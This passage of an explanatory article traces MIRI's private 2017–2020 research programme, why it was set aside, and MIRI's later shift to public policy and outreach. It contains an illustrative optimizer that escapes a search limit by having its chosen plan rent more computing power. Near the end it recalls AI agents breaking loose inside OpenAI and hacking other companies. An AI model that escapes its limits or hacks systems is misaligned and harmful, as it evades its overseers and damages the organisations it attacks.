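| The final 92 pairs, with scores also at least two points apart | 77% |

The 77%, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin, describes the easier cases, where confident people had seen a large difference in quality. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

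These were plans for experiments. Finished research may be easier to judge, particularly if it includes proofs. A reviewer could have checked a secret MIRI theorem almost as easily as a published one. But much of deconfusion consists of better questions and concepts, which a reviewer would have to assess by judgement.

A donor who relied on one trusted reader would thus have received an opinion that another reader might well have rejected. Several readers who could argue with one another would probably have judged the research better, but each additional reader might have leaked it. A language model could read private research without remembering it afterwards, which would remove much of that risk. But the best model that Baig and colleagues tested agreed with the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time.

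## The unpublished research programme of 2017 to 2020

Most of the research that donors could not read belonged to a programme that MIRI began in 2017 and that was its largest project until the end of 2020. MIRI kept the technical details private but described the programme's aims and tools in general terms and later reported how the work had gone.

### What MIRI was trying to build

According to MIRI, the programme grew out of separate ideas by Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had written the 2014 agenda with Soares. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work around 2015, without knowing whether her intuitions would hold up. MIRI saw the programme as a way to approach its old problems from new angles. It warned that anyone unimpressed by logical induction would probably not like the new work either.

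In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI had explained why it wanted a different kind of AI. It expected most routes to AGI to produce systems that nobody could align afterwards without years of delay. Developers would need to know which problem each part of a system was working on and how the parts interacted, much as security engineers can explain why a well-built program has no unforeseen weakness. MIRI hoped to find designs that made this possible and to share what it learned with leading developers.

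The most ambitious of the programme's three themes was to find new foundations for optimization that could replace gradient descent. These foundations had to be as broadly applicable, but transparent and easier to align from the start. MIRI admitted that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but thought its own approach had a chance.

The second theme was how to make parts of a system's thinking readable *as* thinking. Older AI programs were readable in this sense because they followed hand-written rules, and a programmer could look up the rule behind each step. But they never came close to general intelligence. Neural networks can do far more, though their individual numbers mean little to a reader. MIRI wanted readable parts without going back to hand-written rules or entirely giving up the kind of processing that networks do.

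The third theme was to run experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than the ones researchers had previously put into software. MIRI did not name the problems, but it gave recruits one example of a question the work might help answer, which was whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer.

A made-up example shows why this is hard. Suppose a program may consider 1,000 plans and pick the best. One can measure the strength of this search by how many times it halves the set of plans, which is about 10, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the winning plan is "rent a bigger computer and search a billion plans", the second search halves its set about 30 times, and the limit on the first search does not prevent this. A useful limit would have to cover everything the chosen plan sets in motion, and somebody would have to define what that includes.

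### Why typed code might help

MIRI wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory. A type specifies what kind of data a piece of code accepts and returns. If a function takes a length and a programmer passes it a weight, the computer can reject the program before running it. MIRI released none of its code, so the examples here are textbook ones.

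Haskell's types carry more information than those of most programming languages. A function that turns one number into another can only calculate. If it could also open a file or send a message, it would normally need a different type, so a reader can rule out many kinds of behaviour without looking inside the function. Similarly, a function that accepts a list of any type and returns a list of the same type can drop, repeat or rearrange the items, but it can't create new ones, because the items could be of any type.

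"Dependent" types go further because they can refer to particular values. A programmer can require that joining a list of length *m* to a list of length *n* always gives a list of length *m* + *n*, and the computer will reject any code that might break the rule. In a suitable language, a type can express a whole mathematical statement, and a program of that type is then a proof of it. MIRI told recruits that they would get clear feedback from the questions "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?". With dependent types, the two questions are nearly the same. Haskell supports dependent types only in part, but MIRI (2019) wanted programmers who had experience with them.

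This fits deconfusion quite well, because a researcher who can't say what type an idea has may not understand it yet. It helps less with the alignment problem, because the computer can check that a program matches its type but not that the programmer chose the right type. For example, code meant to join lists of lengths *m* and *n* could return one item repeated *m* + *n* times and still pass the check. Somebody would still have to state what an AI system should do, and MIRI thought nobody yet knew how.

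### Hiring engineers

Agent foundations had needed mathematicians who shared MIRI's taste in problems, because they had little else to guide their choice of what to try next. The new work seemed to MIRI to "give out its own guideposts". It also involved a lot of ordinary engineering, since researchers wanted software to test their intuitions and infrastructure to run those tests quickly. An excellent engineer could therefore speed up the work without sharing all of Soares's instincts.

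MIRI looked for people at the level of Google's stronger programmers. It did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience, though anyone joining its most exciting projects had to work in Berkeley. Shlegeris handled many of the first conversations and could help skilled programmers take time off to study. Most hires and job trials came through the all-expenses-paid workshops MIRI ran with CFAR. They held eight in 2019, and MIRI planned ten for 2020.

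Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, joined MIRI in 2018. He mainly pursued his own goal of making programming languages fast and highly reliable, but he also advised on MIRI's engineering projects and helped it recruit through his contacts. Another engineer, Jeremy Schlatter, had worked on OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff in two years and expected a ninth in February, for a total of 20. It had aimed to add about ten.

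### From confidence to "largely failed"

In November 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually lead to ways of tackling every basic alignment problem, meaning those that people would need to solve before an AGI could safely carry out limited tasks. He was encouraged that one line of inquiry kept leading to another, and that seemingly unrelated strands of research were connected.

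A year later he told donors that progress had been slower than expected but that he had a sense of "steady progress". He described difficulties that he and others had stared at for hours before realising they had been thinking about something wrongly, and said he felt less confused each week. As an example, he said that three apparently different problems might all turn out to need order theory, the mathematics of rankings in which some pairs of items can't be compared. But he was disappointed that so much time had gone into sorting out his own ideas. He had expected more exciting results by then and still expected them "reasonably soon".

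In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI told newsletter readers that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was looking for approaches more likely to succeed. According to MIRI, many staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some tried to rescue the work, some moved to other experiments, and others left because the new direction did not suit their skills.

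The 2019 report is the most revealing of the three because it tests the idea of deconfusion. By his own account, Soares had spent a year becoming steadily less confused, and a year later he stopped treating the project as his main effort. The feeling may have been misleading, or the researchers may have understood more but still not enough. Either way, feeling less confused was a poor guide to how close they were to a result.

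Part of the reason for stopping was the deadline. Soares thought that if work on alignment is going slowly enough, researchers do better to abandon it for something that might be ready before the first AGI. Some invented numbers show how this can be right even for a promising project. Suppose one project has a 40% chance of working but needs 15 years, and there is a 20% chance that AGI takes longer than that. Another has only a 15% chance of working but needs five years, and there is an 80% chance that AGI takes longer. Their chances of being ready in time are

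First project: 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%

Second project: 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%

So "failed" here need not mean that anyone had shown the ideas were wrong. MIRI's difficulty was that it had no second project. It remained just as pessimistic about most other groups' proposals, and said that whatever it tried next would probably not resemble them.

Soares gave three possible causes but did not know which was right: MIRI had carried the work out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed. If the work was done badly, a better team would have reason to try again. If the subject was too hard, a later team might still succeed with more time. A flawed theory would be a reason for everyone to stay away. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because they have seen neither the theory nor the code.

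Publishing an account of the failure might have saved others from repeating it. MIRI could have answered that the old reason for secrecy still applied, because a theory Soares had some hope for might also have helped capabilities research.

### The expectations of 2018

MIRI made four predictions in 2018 that one can compare with what followed.

MIRI expected the research to last, but its leaders stopped making it their main effort after about two years. MIRI continued to support it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

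MIRI expected the disclosure policy to speed up its research significantly on net, but progress was slower than it had hoped in both 2019 and 2020. This doesn't prove that secrecy slowed the research, which might have gone even more slowly in the open, and Soares did not list secrecy among the causes of the slow progress. Secrecy could still have contributed to the first cause he listed, since a fresh reader can sometimes spot the kind of wrongly framed problem that Soares described staring at for hours.

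MIRI also expected progress to grow with the number of good engineers and mathematicians it had. It nearly doubled its research staff, and in December 2019 it was still optimistic that more staff hours would mean faster progress and wanted about ten more people by the end of 2021. A year later it was changing direction. MIRI never published a measure of output, so the extra engineers may well have got more done, but evidently it was again short of a rare kind of thinker, as it had been before 2017. In 2022 a member of staff wrote that MIRI most needed people who could come up with promising new ideas, followed by executives who could run large projects almost alone. The staff member advised other applicants to try Redwood Research, a newer alignment group that wanted engineers much more.

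In his last prediction, Soares promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually" on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does. He had come across the solution while working on the new programme. The paper is not among the write-ups that MIRI highlighted in December 2019 or December 2020. Those were selections, but MIRI would hardly have left out a solution to one of the main problems in its 2014 agenda. So the paper did not come out soon, and if it came out later, MIRI published it quietly. The solution was the one concrete result that Soares had credited, at least loosely, to the new work, and outsiders could not check it.

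### What continued, and what insiders have said

After the 2020 announcement, a MIRI employee explained that MIRI was cutting back the directions it had started in 2017 and continuing its work on agent foundations and embedded agency. Some readers had thought it was giving up its mathematical research too. That year, for example, Kosoy and Appel published a revised paper on approximation algorithms in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. The older programme, which MIRI had thought harder to speed up, stayed at MIRI until June 2024, about three and a half years after MIRI's leaders stopped making the newer one their main effort.

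Staff have since said more about the failure than about the research. In 2022 one employee said that, as they understood it, Soares and Yudkowsky thought MIRI's work was producing results, but too slowly to matter to humanity's survival. This agrees with Soares's point about the deadline, but the employee was describing all of MIRI's research and gave no example from the private part.

Another employee, answering questions about the 2025 fundraiser, described a "research push of 2020/2021" as an ambitious project with many people working on a speculative idea. The employee said it had essentially come to nothing but still thought it had been the right bet. The dates don't match the end of the 2017 programme well, so this may have been a separate attempt. The employee also said that MIRI's internal estimates of whether a project would work seemed quite accurate. MIRI published no such estimate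 for the 2017 programme, and Soares's expectation of exciting results "reasonably soon" counts against that claim.

MIRI also became more willing to share its thinking. In 2022 it released a document that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2017 about what a trustworthy AGI project would need. Staff had wanted to publish it for years but never produced a revision they liked, so they released it almost unedited. An employee explained that MIRI was now less sure of the best way forward and so saw more value in candid discussion with others. Soares and Yudkowsky also had more time for such discussion, since they were no longer concentrating on alignment research. In 2018, by contrast, MIRI had kept its ideas private partly because it was confident that a small group could make faster progress alone. The document was about how to run a project, though, and contained none of the technical work.

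### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and talking with other people who worked on AI risk. In 2023 it changed its strategy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and in a poll that autumn its researchers' median estimate was nine years until AGI. They had also become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time.

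Meanwhile, the public had reacted better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader opened it by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

MIRI announced the new strategy in January 2024. In its April newsletter, the first since July 2022, MIRI called broad public communication and policy change its "new top priority". It wanted governments to agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI thought this was very unlikely to work, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

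In 2018 MIRI said that it was "simply and only" trying to make research progress, and that outreach was not where its advantage lay. By outreach it meant persuading machine-learning researchers to take safety seriously. By 2024 it had reversed its position and wanted to persuade governments and the public to stop the research it thought dangerous, which requires much less agreement about how alignment works. One insider dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that technical arguments for regulators and AI companies were scarcer than public ones.

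The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work would yield significant results in time. The same argument had ended the 2017 programme as MIRI's main effort, but MIRI had kept its agent foundations research at that point. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or supporting it as an independent group within MIRI, but decided against both. Demski was blunter in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The discussions before the decision had taken up much of his research time that year.

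Readers of the announcement asked why MIRI would stop funding the research that the pause it wanted was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and would consider more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. This was only a partial answer, because a long pause would remove the deadline that had made the work look too slow. However, MIRI could reasonably have replied that it had to secure the pause first.

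Another reader wanted MIRI to review its 2013 decision to concentrate on technical research. The reader wondered how much influence MIRI would have had if it had kept the Singularity Summit, the annual conference it sold to make room for mathematics. Nobody can know, but in 2023 MIRI had to rebuild some of the public presence it had given up ten years earlier.

### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. It became a New York Times bestseller. That December, MIRI (2025) held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million for public communication and for a technical governance team, which studies how countries could verify and enforce a halt. It told donors that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 until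 about 2022, although this leaves out several years of community-building. MIRI still supported a small amount of its own alignment research.

The contrast with 2018 became sharper in 2026. Soares had once said that explaining MIRI's views was no longer a priority, but MIRI now launched AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary every day on subjects including jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that people who have never thought about extinction may listen to MIRI on that subject if they already read it on others. MIRI's governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference and had written a sample treaty to show that a halt was feasible. Soares planned to speak at a protest in San Francisco in March, and MIRI (2026) reported that he, Yudkowsky and other researchers had briefed Senator Bernie Sanders.

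In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a post of the same name, in which they recalled how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI that May and later hacked other companies. MIRI also gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. By November it was running an advertising campaign, with plans for cinemas and for outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the campaign's video neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would threaten anyone. Another user thought the video was fine because plenty of people already distrusted AI companies.

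MIRI's newest blog posts that month were about policy and public outreach. Its summer newsletter did not mention the disclosure rule. Formally ending the rule would change little about most of MIRI's current work, because work such as a draft treaty is useful only if governments read it. The employee who answered questions about the 2025 fundraiser said that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier for fear of speeding up AI, but that people made a little too much of this. The employee said MIRI had other reasons for not publishing a full list of its projects and their costs, such as wanting to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one to donors.
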